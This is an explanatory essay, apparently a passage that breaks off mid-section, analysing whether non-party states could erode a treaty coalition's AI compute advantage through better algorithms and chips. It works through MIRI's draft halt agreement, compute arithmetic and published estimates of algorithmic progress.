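# Whether states outside an AI agreement could erode its compute advantage with better algorithms and chips

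## The argument, and what a coalition's compute advantage is

Developers make today's most capable AI systems by training neural networks. During training, a program adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the network performs well on a very large set of examples. This takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which run on specialised AI chips. One such operation is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the total number used to train a model is that model's training compute. Analysts usually measure AI chips against the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, and express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same capacity.

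A model's capability depends on the algorithms used to train it as well as on compute. "Algorithms" here loosely means the methods of training, including the design of the network, the choice of data, and the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability as these methods improve. Chips also improve, performing more operations per dollar. Together, the two trends cut the cost of training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

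Governments that want to limit AI have a practical reason to start with chips. Anyone can copy software, and researchers can move abroad, but AI chips are expensive physical goods that a leading developer needs in the thousands, and they come through a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all the advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A group of states that controlled this chain and monitored the chips already sold could in principle decide who can train which AI models. Such a group is a coalition, its members are party states, and a state outside it is a non-party state.

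Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on an essay that recommends a deal between all major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The aim is for superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) to arrive over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, wants a complete halt, and its staff have written the most detailed plan for one.

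### The agreement that MIRI drafted

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), a treaty written out article by article. The United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to report in advance, get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and use methods from an approved list. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train freely. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

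These numbers are deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would have prohibited it. Scher and colleagues chose a level at which they do not expect 2025 algorithms to be dangerous, with some room for future improvements. They describe the figures as guesses that negotiators should revise.

Limits on training are hard to enforce unless inspectors can find the chips, so the treaty would require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the plan, are roughly what a well-funded university lab has. The limit is high enough that few private individuals own that much hardware, but low enough that sixteen chips would take impractically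 long to reach the banned level of training. A lower limit would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

Party states would generally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the agreement. They would also restrict their own research into better algorithms and chips, because such research could still raise capabilities if only training compute were limited. Scher and colleagues believe the whole design would be technically sufficient if states put it in place now, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it. The version published under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) includes both the claim and the warning.

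The research restrictions bind only the parties. In a later post about states that stay outside the agreement, the team at MIRI acknowledges that these states may keep improving chips and algorithms, which lowers the size of cluster that dangerous work requires. The team writes that, in the extreme, this progress could "nullify the compute advantage of the coalition", but only after "many years" of research by a compute-poor state, one with a small fraction of the chips that the leading developers hold. The post does not specify how many years or include a calculation to support the claim.

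### The argument in four premises

Written out, the worry runs as follows.

1. States outside the agreement can keep doing research on algorithms and chips.
2. That research shrinks the cluster that a dangerous capability requires.
3. The shrunken cluster comes within the means of at least one of those states.
4. The coalition does not stop that state first.

If all four hold, the coalition's control of chips no longer prevents what it was meant to prevent.

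Premise 1 seems easy to accept as far as permission to do research goes, since a treaty does not bind a state that has not signed it. Success is much less certain, and depends largely on whether a small group of researchers can make progress without the leaders' published work and with little experiment compute, which is the FLOP used for trial runs of new methods rather than for the final training run. A state short of chips for training is also short of chips for experiments, so premises 1 and 3 are not independent.

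Past trends support premise 2. Scher and colleagues infer from them that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and this is their main reason for restricting research at all. The premise is vague about "a dangerous capability", which could mean something a laboratory has already built or something nobody has built.

A short formula shows what premises 2 and 3 ask for:

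chips needed = training compute required ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds available)

Research on algorithms reduces the compute needed for training, and research on chips increases the number of operations a chip can perform per second. A state can also use fewer chips if it trains for longer. One that will wait two years for a result needs half the chips of one that wants it in a year. A state outside the agreement can use a better algorithm as soon as it learns it, but a better chip design is of little use to it without a factory that can make the chip or a seller who will supply it.

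As for premise 4, the draft treaty lets the coalition tighten its limits as the technology changes and permits sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. A non-party state therefore has to finish before anyone intervenes. Scher and colleagues also expect that the halt may have to last decades, until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. If erosion took fifteen years, it would not threaten a ten-year halt but would defeat a thirty-year one, so "many years" is reassuring only if we know how long the coalition needs.

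### A lead and a barrier

A familiar reply to the argument is that the coalition stays ahead because it has more chips, and better algorithms help whoever has more chips. This is largely right in an open race, and Pilz and colleagues give the clearest account of why.

Pilz and colleagues model performance as a function of investment, in two steps. Investment buys compute, at a rate that depends on the price and speed of chips, and the compute yields performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms. An improvement in chips or algorithms therefore has two effects. A given level of performance takes less investment to reach, which they call the access effect, and a given investment yields more performance, which is the performance effect.

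They illustrate it with three actors: a large investor, a mid-sized one, and an individual with a small budget. At the start, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". The large investor can after one round of improvement, the mid-sized investor after a second, and the individual after a third. By then the large investor has moved well beyond X, so the order of the actors stays the same even though the capability has spread.

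The illustration assumes that everyone's budget stays constant and that everyone receives the improvements equally. The gap widens when Pilz and colleagues relax either assumption. Large investors have raised their spending faster than others, and they increasingly keep their best algorithms to themselves.

All of this concerns a lead, where both sides are still advancing. A coalition that has halted has chosen to give up the performance effect, because its members may not train above 10^24 FLOP or use methods off the approved list, however many chips they own. Its chip controls still provide a barrier that keeps others from reaching a fixed level of capability. That barrier depends on the compute gap, which is the compute that the capability requires divided by the compute that the outsider can obtain. The coalition's own stock of chips is not part of this ratio.

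Suppose the coalition holds a million H100-equivalents and an outsider holds a thousand. If algorithms improve tenfold and both sides benefit, each side's effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) also rises tenfold, so the coalition keeps its thousand-to-one lead. But the outsider can now reach a given capability sooner. If training that capability used to require 10^26 FLOP and now requires 10^25, a thousand H100s running at a realistic rate would need less than ten months instead of eight years.

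Pilz and colleagues describe something similar, which they call a performance ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Since then, extra compute has hardly improved them, and everyone else has caught up with the leaders. Once the leaders reach a ceiling, the performance effect fades but the access effect continues. A halt has the same result because it puts the leaders under a legal ceiling. But a legal ceiling is worse for them than a natural one, because it doesn't limit states outside the agreement, which can overtake them.

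Besides the barrier, the coalition would still have its chips, which it may use to run existing models. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders who have lost their edge in quality can still defend themselves by running more copies or faster ones. The coalition could also start training again. This lead in reserve might deter an outsider who wants superintelligence in order to win. On MIRI's view, however, it offers little comfort, because MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to be a catastrophe whoever builds it. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project elsewhere against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

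The slowdown that Axios reported is between a race and a halt. Its supporters want companies in several countries to keep scaling up, slowly and under verification. Outsiders would then have to catch up with a coalition that was still advancing, so the coalition would keep part of the performance effect. But it would also be approaching the level that MIRI wants nobody to reach.

### Levels that someone has reached, and levels that nobody has

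Almost all the evidence that compute requirements fall, including the ImageNet figure, comes from capabilities that already existed. Pilz and colleagues give another example. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Mosaic knew that the result was possible and roughly how much compute was enough, and it could study plenty of published work on how to achieve it.

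Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for such a capability falls once someone has reached it. Frontier progress is how fast better algorithms raise the best capability that anyone has, at a given amount of compute. The two rates can differ, and which one a state outside a global halt needs depends on its aim. To reproduce the best model that existed when the halt began, it needs catch-up progress. To build superintelligence, it needs frontier progress, because nobody is ahead of it to copy. Pilz and colleagues note that, historically, large compute investors have been the ones to discover new capabilities. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, showed abilities in mathematics and coding that earlier models lacked. A state with little compute would have to be an exception to this pattern to build superintelligence.

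Nobody can work out the compute gap for a level of capability that hasn't been reached, because nobody knows how much compute that level requires. Scher and colleagues say that the scale of training at which AI becomes especially dangerous is unknown, and they set their thresholds low for that reason. Superintelligence might need a thousand times more compute than any run so far, or only a modest amount used in a way no one has thought of yet.

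The timing of the halt determines whether states outside the agreement could create a given danger by catching up with existing models or would have to surpass them. Scher and colleagues want states to stop before anyone has trained a system that can do much of AI research by itself. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much merely by running. Each stronger model that a laboratory finishes before an agreement takes effect adds another capability that outside states could gain just by catching up.

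States outside the agreement would not need to catch up to some capability levels, because models that reach them are already public. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and no treaty can recall them. A non-party state would start from the best of these models and would need chips only to run them and train them further, which is why the draft sets a lower ceiling, 10^23 FLOP, for further training.

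### What a number of chips amounts to

Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40% of the rated speed is a reasonable working assumption. A year has about 31.5 million seconds. One H100 therefore delivers

989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 31.5 × 10^6 ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year.

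Sixteen of these chips perform 2 × 10^23 operations, and a thousand perform 1.25 × 10^25. Scher and colleagues assume a more generous rate, half the chip's rated speed in FP8, a coarser 8-bit format in which it performs about twice as many operations per second. Since the treaty counts operations in whichever format gives the higher total, a run in FP8 reaches the limits sooner.

| H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year (FP16, 40%) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (FP16, 40%) | Time to 10^24 FLOP as Scher and colleagues reckon it (FP8, 50%) |
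|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 × 10^22 | 80 years | 32 years |
| 16 | 2 × 10^23 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.25 × 10^24 | 10 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 4 weeks | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 3 days | 1 day |
| 100,000 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 7 hours | 3 hours |

The largest cluster that escapes monitoring thus needs between two and five years to reach the banned level. The lower ceiling is less secure, because sixteen chips could put 10^23 FLOP of further training into an existing model in six months on the cautious assumption, or in ten or eleven weeks on the generous one.

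The same figures show how much algorithms would have to improve to close a compute gap. Suppose a capability requires 10^26 FLOP with present methods, and a state outside the agreement is willing to train for a year. With sixteen chips, it would need algorithms 500 times more efficient than today's. With a thousand chips, it would need them to be 8 times more efficient. If the compute required falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the eightfold improvement takes about two years and the 500-fold improvement takes just under six. These are best cases for the state, because they assume it uses every chip for one training run and leaves none for the experiments needed to find better algorithms.

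### Three coalitions

How much the argument matters depends on who is outside. One possibility is that middle powers, states without the means to compete at the frontier, form a coalition while the United States and China both stay out, and try to pressure them into joining. The non-parties would then hold most of the compute, and the coalition would have no advantage to erode. A chart by the commentator Dror Poleg, last updated in August 2026 and drawn from a database of notable models, shows the two countries with nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the coalition included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, it could cut off the supply of new chips, since ASML,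 TSMC and two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, a crucial component, are in those countries. That would slow the growth of the superpowers' stock of chips but would not reduce the stock they already have. Better algorithms would weaken the embargo by letting the superpowers do more with each chip, but the superpowers could train frontier models from the first day even without better algorithms.

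A US-led coalition without China would have a large compute advantage, but of the wrong kind. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). It puts the median at roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Epoch AI's rough estimate of the world's operating stock at the time is about 16 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. If every chip owner outside China joined the coalition, it would have about seven times China's compute, which is a considerable lead in a race.

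It is a very weak barrier. Two million H100-equivalents running at 40% of their rated speed deliver 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP a year and would pass the treaty's 10^24 limit in about twenty minutes. No government could put its country's whole stock on a single run, since the chips have many owners and most are busy with other work. But a tenth of the stock would still produce 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, which is 250 times the 10^25 level that only about 30 models had passed by 2025, according to MIRI. China could continue from where the coalition stopped without a breakthrough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and they treat both countries' membership as necessary for any workable agreement.

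The remaining case is the coalition MIRI has in mind, which includes the United States and China and leaves only smaller states outside. These states really are short of compute, so the argument from research is needed to explain how one of them could do with few chips what now takes a great many. The barrier for such a state is the compute that a dangerous capability requires, not the 10^24 FLOP limit, which applies only to parties. A state with a thousand H100-equivalents could pass that limit in a month and match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 in three. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires. If it is 10^27 FLOP with present methods, that state would need 80 times as much compute as its chips could supply in a year; if it is 10^29, it would need 8,000 times as much.

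The coalition's share of the world's chips is also a poor guide to its compute advantage. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk from unregistered chips inside party states depends on their absolute number as well as their proportion, and the same is true of chips abroad. A coalition that held 99% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 would leave 160,000 outside. Spread across fifty countries, that is about 3,000 each, but a single country with all of them could perform 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year. MIRI therefore considers it vital that every state with very large numbers of advanced chips joins, and proposes trade restrictions and sanctions on those that refuse.

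## How fast the compute needed for a known capability falls

The draft treaty assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. In December 2025, a month after the draft came out, its first author, Aaron Scher, estimated in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the requirement had recently been falling by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, with 20 as his best guess. At a factor of 20, the 500-fold improvement in the earlier sixteen-chip example would take about two years instead of almost six. Other researchers have published figures across most of this range, partly because they disagree and partly because they measured different things.

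### What anyone can observe

The least training compute anyone has used to reach a given score on a capability test falls over time, and the factor by which it falls in a year is the rate of catch-up progress. Calculating this rate requires a release date, a test score and an estimate of training compute for each model, and all three are available for many models.

Measuring frontier progress requires a comparison with a model that nobody trained. To find out how much two years of better methods added to the best model of 2025, one would have to compare it with a model built using 2025's compute and 2023's methods. If somebody had trained that model in 2023, it would have set the record then, and any later model that matched it would count as catching up. Researchers usually get around this by training a family of smaller models with the old methods, at several levels of compute, and extrapolating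 from them.

Many studies report one number and use it for both rates. This is correct if better methods help training runs of every size equally, because the whole curve of capability against compute then shifts by the same factor. The two rates differ if a method helps large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes of this kind.

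### Lines and equations

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who reviewed the published estimates in February 2026, sorts the methods into "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics".

A researcher can estimate the yearly rate by picking a capability level, finding each model that reached it with less compute than any model before, and fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The slope of the line is the yearly rate. This method assumes very little about how compute produces capability. But the line usually rests on only a handful of models, and two released close together can badly distort the slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, illustrates this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound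 to a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

The statistical approach starts from an equation. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper it has the form

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models from the same family, which differ in size but share their methods. They then used k to calculate b for every other model. If b rises in one year by as much as a tenfold increase in compute would add to capability, methods have improved tenfold that year. The weak point is k, which they estimated from twelve models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama. Any error in k directly affects the estimated rate of improvement.

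The form of an equation can also be wrong. An earlier model by Ho assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, argued that because of this assumption, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the model's estimate. Ho concedes that this criticism could be devastating.

### The estimates

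The threefold figure comes from that earlier model. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues fitted it to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year. Their original 95% interval corresponds to 1.8 to 6.4 times a year, but with updated data it widened to 1.5 to 64 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study.

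The 2024 estimate is now mostly of historical interest. Its data stop in 2023, and it covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since put much more effort into post-training, which then teaches the model to follow instructions and, in "reasoning" models, to work through a problem at length before answering. The *Rosetta Stone* paper has newer data and includes some of the gains from post-training. Its main method gives a factor of 6, with a 95% interval from 2 to 50, and a different way of fitting the equation gives 20. Drawing lines gives about 10, with individual results from 2 to 400, but Ho and colleagues treat that only as a rough check.

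Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they found that the horizon grows roughly as the 0.45th power of training compute. The best models' horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.45, compute alone would have had to grow about 14-fold a year to produce that trend. Training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, so better methods have to account for the remaining factor of three. They estimate this factor at 3.5, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 40.

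The most useful recent study is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026). They gathered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their equation has a separate term for each major developer, to allow for some being better than others. They found that improvements shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first part of the period and the last, or a factor of about 3.5 a year.

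The least compute that had reached a modest fixed score, 15% after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. This took at most 26 months, so the yearly factors are at least 6 and 60. A single dataset therefore supports a yearly factor of 3.5, 6 or 60, depending on whether one measures methods that everyone shares, the most efficient model from a major developer, or the most efficient model from any developer.

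The spread arises partly because efficiency varies widely even among one company's models. Mertens and colleagues find that a developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times more out of its compute than one at the 10th percentile. Searching for the model that reaches a given score with the least compute therefore selects from the efficient end of that range. This can be the right measure for a state outside an agreement, which needs only one training recipe that works, provided that the recipe is public and the model is as good as its score suggests.

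Progress at the frontier looks different in the same dataset. The training compute of the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold over the period, and Mertens and colleagues calculate that this growth can account for the entire rise in the top score. Their compute figures for the largest commercial models are estimates from outside the companies, but the conclusion holds when they leave those models out.

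Prices offer a partial cross-check, because running a model takes compute too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. The factor is about 3 after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and, by looking only at open models, competition. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), published in October, gives the newest combined estimate, a factor of about 2.5 a year with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight in that average goes to the falling cost of running models, which Tadepalli set out to estimate. Another sixth goes to an estimate that is close to zero because it leaves out every method whose benefit grows with scale. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a state needs for training.

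None of the estimates fully captures post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute they spend on it. According to one estimate that Ho lists, post-training gains in the first reasoning models were worth roughly a tenfold increase in compute on tests of science and mathematics. His best guess, with post-training included, is that the compute requirement falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Eli Lifland, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, estimates a factor of 6.3 a year.

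| Estimate | Data and method | Fall per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only; equation | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, updated data) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Equation | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Lines | 10× | 2× to 400× (spread of results) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons and two model families; equation | 3.5× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
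| Scher, for MIRI | Models from 2023 to 2025; lines | 16× (median), 57× (weighted mean) | |
| Scher's own view | The above plus other evidence | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025; equation, shared methods only | about 3.5× | |
| Ho, 2026 | Judgement, with post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, quotes the whole range from 3 to 60. The higher numbers in the table come mostly from lines and the lower ones from equations. Scher's estimate, which comes from lines, is the fastest and the most directly about catching up.

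### How Scher got to 60

Scher took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI's database, keeping only those that Epoch AI rates as confident or likely. He measured capability with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He then drew a line for every fifth point on the index.

| Index score reached | Period | Models on the line | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
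| 5 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | January – September 2025 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | January – September 2025 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | February – September 2025 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | August – September 2025 | 2 | 2× |
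| 55 | August – September 2025 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | August – September 2025 | 2 | 6× |

The median of these results is 16. Scher also took a weighted average of the slopes, giving more weight to levels with more data and none to the last three, and got 57, which he rounds to 60. Without the line at 45 points, that average would be about 25. That line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate, but Scher himself says that nobody made an order of magnitude of progress in that week.

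He also notes that because the method always picks the model with the least compute, any model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated tends to end up on the line. An early version of the analysis showed compute falling 200 times a year, until he found and corrected such errors. He adds that at the low end of the index, the lines start at too much compute. GPT-4 is the first model in his data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, though weaker models that needed less compute had surely passed at least 5 before it. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3 but doesn't appear because it has no compute estimate.

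As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so with 10% added for post-training the total is 8.6 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). Seven and a half months later Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train and did better on nearly everything. The training compute fell 11-fold over that period, a rate of about 46-fold a year.

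Scher chose the pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time, so they do not represent the average. The newer one is a reasoning model, and it generated about 60 million tokens in working through the index, against 8.5 million for the older one. Alibaba trained it with an eleventh of the compute, but running it on the index cost about eleven times as much, roughly $38 instead of $3.40. The higher running cost clearly offset some of the saving in training, but it does not account for all of it, because the two models are also very close when compared before any post-training.

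### Shah's objections

In the discussion under Scher's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that two wasteful models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. By reputation, both had made up for mediocre methods with enormous amounts of compute, so the next developer could easily match them with less. Shah thought that catching up with these two was different from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, and that a single average didn't accurately describe either case.

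Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average dropped from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew the claim, but he noted that the drop in the average was large for removing only two models and probably came from Grok 3 alone. He said he trusted the median more.

Shah's complaint about stability held up better. Depending on which compute estimates Scher included, individual lines gave anything from 1.15 to 19,400 times a year, and in one version 10^16. Shah said such numbers mean the method doesn't work. Scher's own tests support this for some levels. At 10 points, where the line has three models, leaving out one model can change the yearly factor from 70 to 1.15 or to ten million. Scher answered that he had no confidence in any exact figure, but that even the low end of his results was mostly above the threefold rate he had previously believed. Different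 ways of filtering the data mostly gave him between 10 and 100 times a year.

Shah also thought that benchmark scores overstate the ability of newer models, because developers increasingly tune their models to well-known benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepted both points as important limitations. Neither estimated how much of the measured fall in compute these effects explain, and there is no convincing published estimate.

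Scher and Shah did not resolve their disagreement about reasoning models. Scher counts reasoning as ordinary algorithmic progress, like earlier improvements in network design. He thinks the cost of running a model hardly matters for catastrophic risk because it is small next to the budget of anyone dangerous, and he cites a paper in which a language model developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that training compute is no longer a fair measure of what a capability costs, and that the cost of running models is significant on the hardest tasks they do today.

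Which of them is right depends on what the outside state wants. A state that needs only one cyberattack can ignore a sevenfold increase in tokens, but the increase matters to a state that wants thousands of copies of a model doing research around the clock, because those copies need chips too.

By the end, Shah and Scher disagreed less than the opening exchange suggested. Shah agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress, and Scher put it at about 20-fold, with an interval wide enough to include nearly everyone else's estimate.

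### A forecast that the index overtook

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later, the least compute used to train a model scoring at least 65 would be around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, about a thirteenth as much, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Shah relied on Scher's data without checking it, and expected the index to overstate real catch-up progress.

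The date has passed, but the prediction can't be checked cleanly because a score of 65 no longer means what it did. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 of the index, which has harder tests. The news site The Decoder reported that the best models scored 50 on it, against 73 on the previous version. As of 6 August, the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). So on the version in use that summer, even the leading model fell short of the 65 points that Scher and Shah expected a small model to reach.

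More changes followed just before the deadline. On 4 September Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science that had become too easy, and added two new tests. Version 4.3 replaced another test and used a harder edition of a third, and by November Sebastian Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* listed scores from version 5.0. Someone could still settle the matter by running the ten original tests on small models from 2026 whose training compute is known. Shah's objection about tuning would apply to the result, though, because developers have had another year with those tests.

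Only the two predictions remain from the exercise. Two people had argued at length about the method, and one expected the compute requirement to fall 20-fold in a year while the other expected 13-fold, a small disagreement by the standards of this literature.

### Better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training methods had improved tenfold a year, they would have improved about a millionfold in that time. Ho finds that hard to believe, because the two models' algorithms aren't all that different. He suspects that most of the gain came from the text the models trained on. GPT-2 learned from web pages that had received little cleaning. Developers now filter their text heavily, generate a lot of it with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they care about. They also buy data from companies such as Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data and had revenue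 of over $1 billion as of August 2025.

Nvidia training runs cited in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) provide direct evidence that data matters this much. Nvidia kept the budget at 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens and changed only the dataset. The average score over ten tasks was 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu (a public collection of educational web pages), 57.0 with another public dataset, and 60.1 with Nvidia's own. That 7-point spread is larger than the gain from the paper's new network design on the same tasks.

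*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, tries to explain the fall in the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a program called nanochat now trains a model of the same quality for $73, roughly 600 times less. The essay's guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, more efficient use of the chips 2.5, and better data 8. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations needed. Together they reduced it by a factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7 per year.

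This is much slower than any estimate in the table, apart from the low ends of some intervals. The essay's author admits having no experience training language models, and the split is guesswork. But the total is solid enough to show that a 60-fold yearly fall can't have applied to GPT-2's level of capability for long, because at that rate the whole 600-fold saving would have taken about a year and seven months.

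Ho isn't sure that data can explain everything either. Several studies tried to exclude models that had learned from the outputs of stronger ones, and they still found very fast progress. Whatever data's exact share, it affects how much of the yearly progress a state outside an agreement could match. Such a state can download a public dataset like FineWeb-Edu as easily as anyone, without AI chips. But the expert-written material that the leading companies buy is private, and generating text with a strong model requires access to one.

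A better dataset also improves a narrower range of skills than a better learning algorithm does. Developers have spent years assembling text that helps with mathematics, coding and exam questions, and the benchmarks behind these estimates mostly test those skills. The compute needed for a good score in mathematics can therefore fall much faster than the compute needed for a dangerous skill for which nobody has published good training data. A state that wanted that skill would first have to make the data.

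## How much of catching up depends on the leaders

All the rates in the last section come from a world where the leading companies publish some of their research, sell access to their best models and lose staff to rivals. A state outside a global halt would get less of this help, and nobody has measured how fast compute requirements would fall without it. The closest evidence comes from companies that have followed the leaders with far less compute. Most of them are Chinese, and most release open-weight models.

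### Following on a tenth of the compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In that essay, Anson Ho asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference by using it better. The gap between the United States and China may be wider. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (December 2026) puts American AI compute at roughly 16 times China's. By the estimates used earlier, the whole world outside China had only seven times China's compute at the end of 2025, so either the gap has grown or one of the figures is off.

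Final training runs differ in compute by about as much as budgets do. Epoch AI's staff estimate that DeepSeek trained R1, its first well-known reasoning model, with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Ho estimates 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 rivalled. He calls this figure speculative, since it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and spent little compute on post-training.

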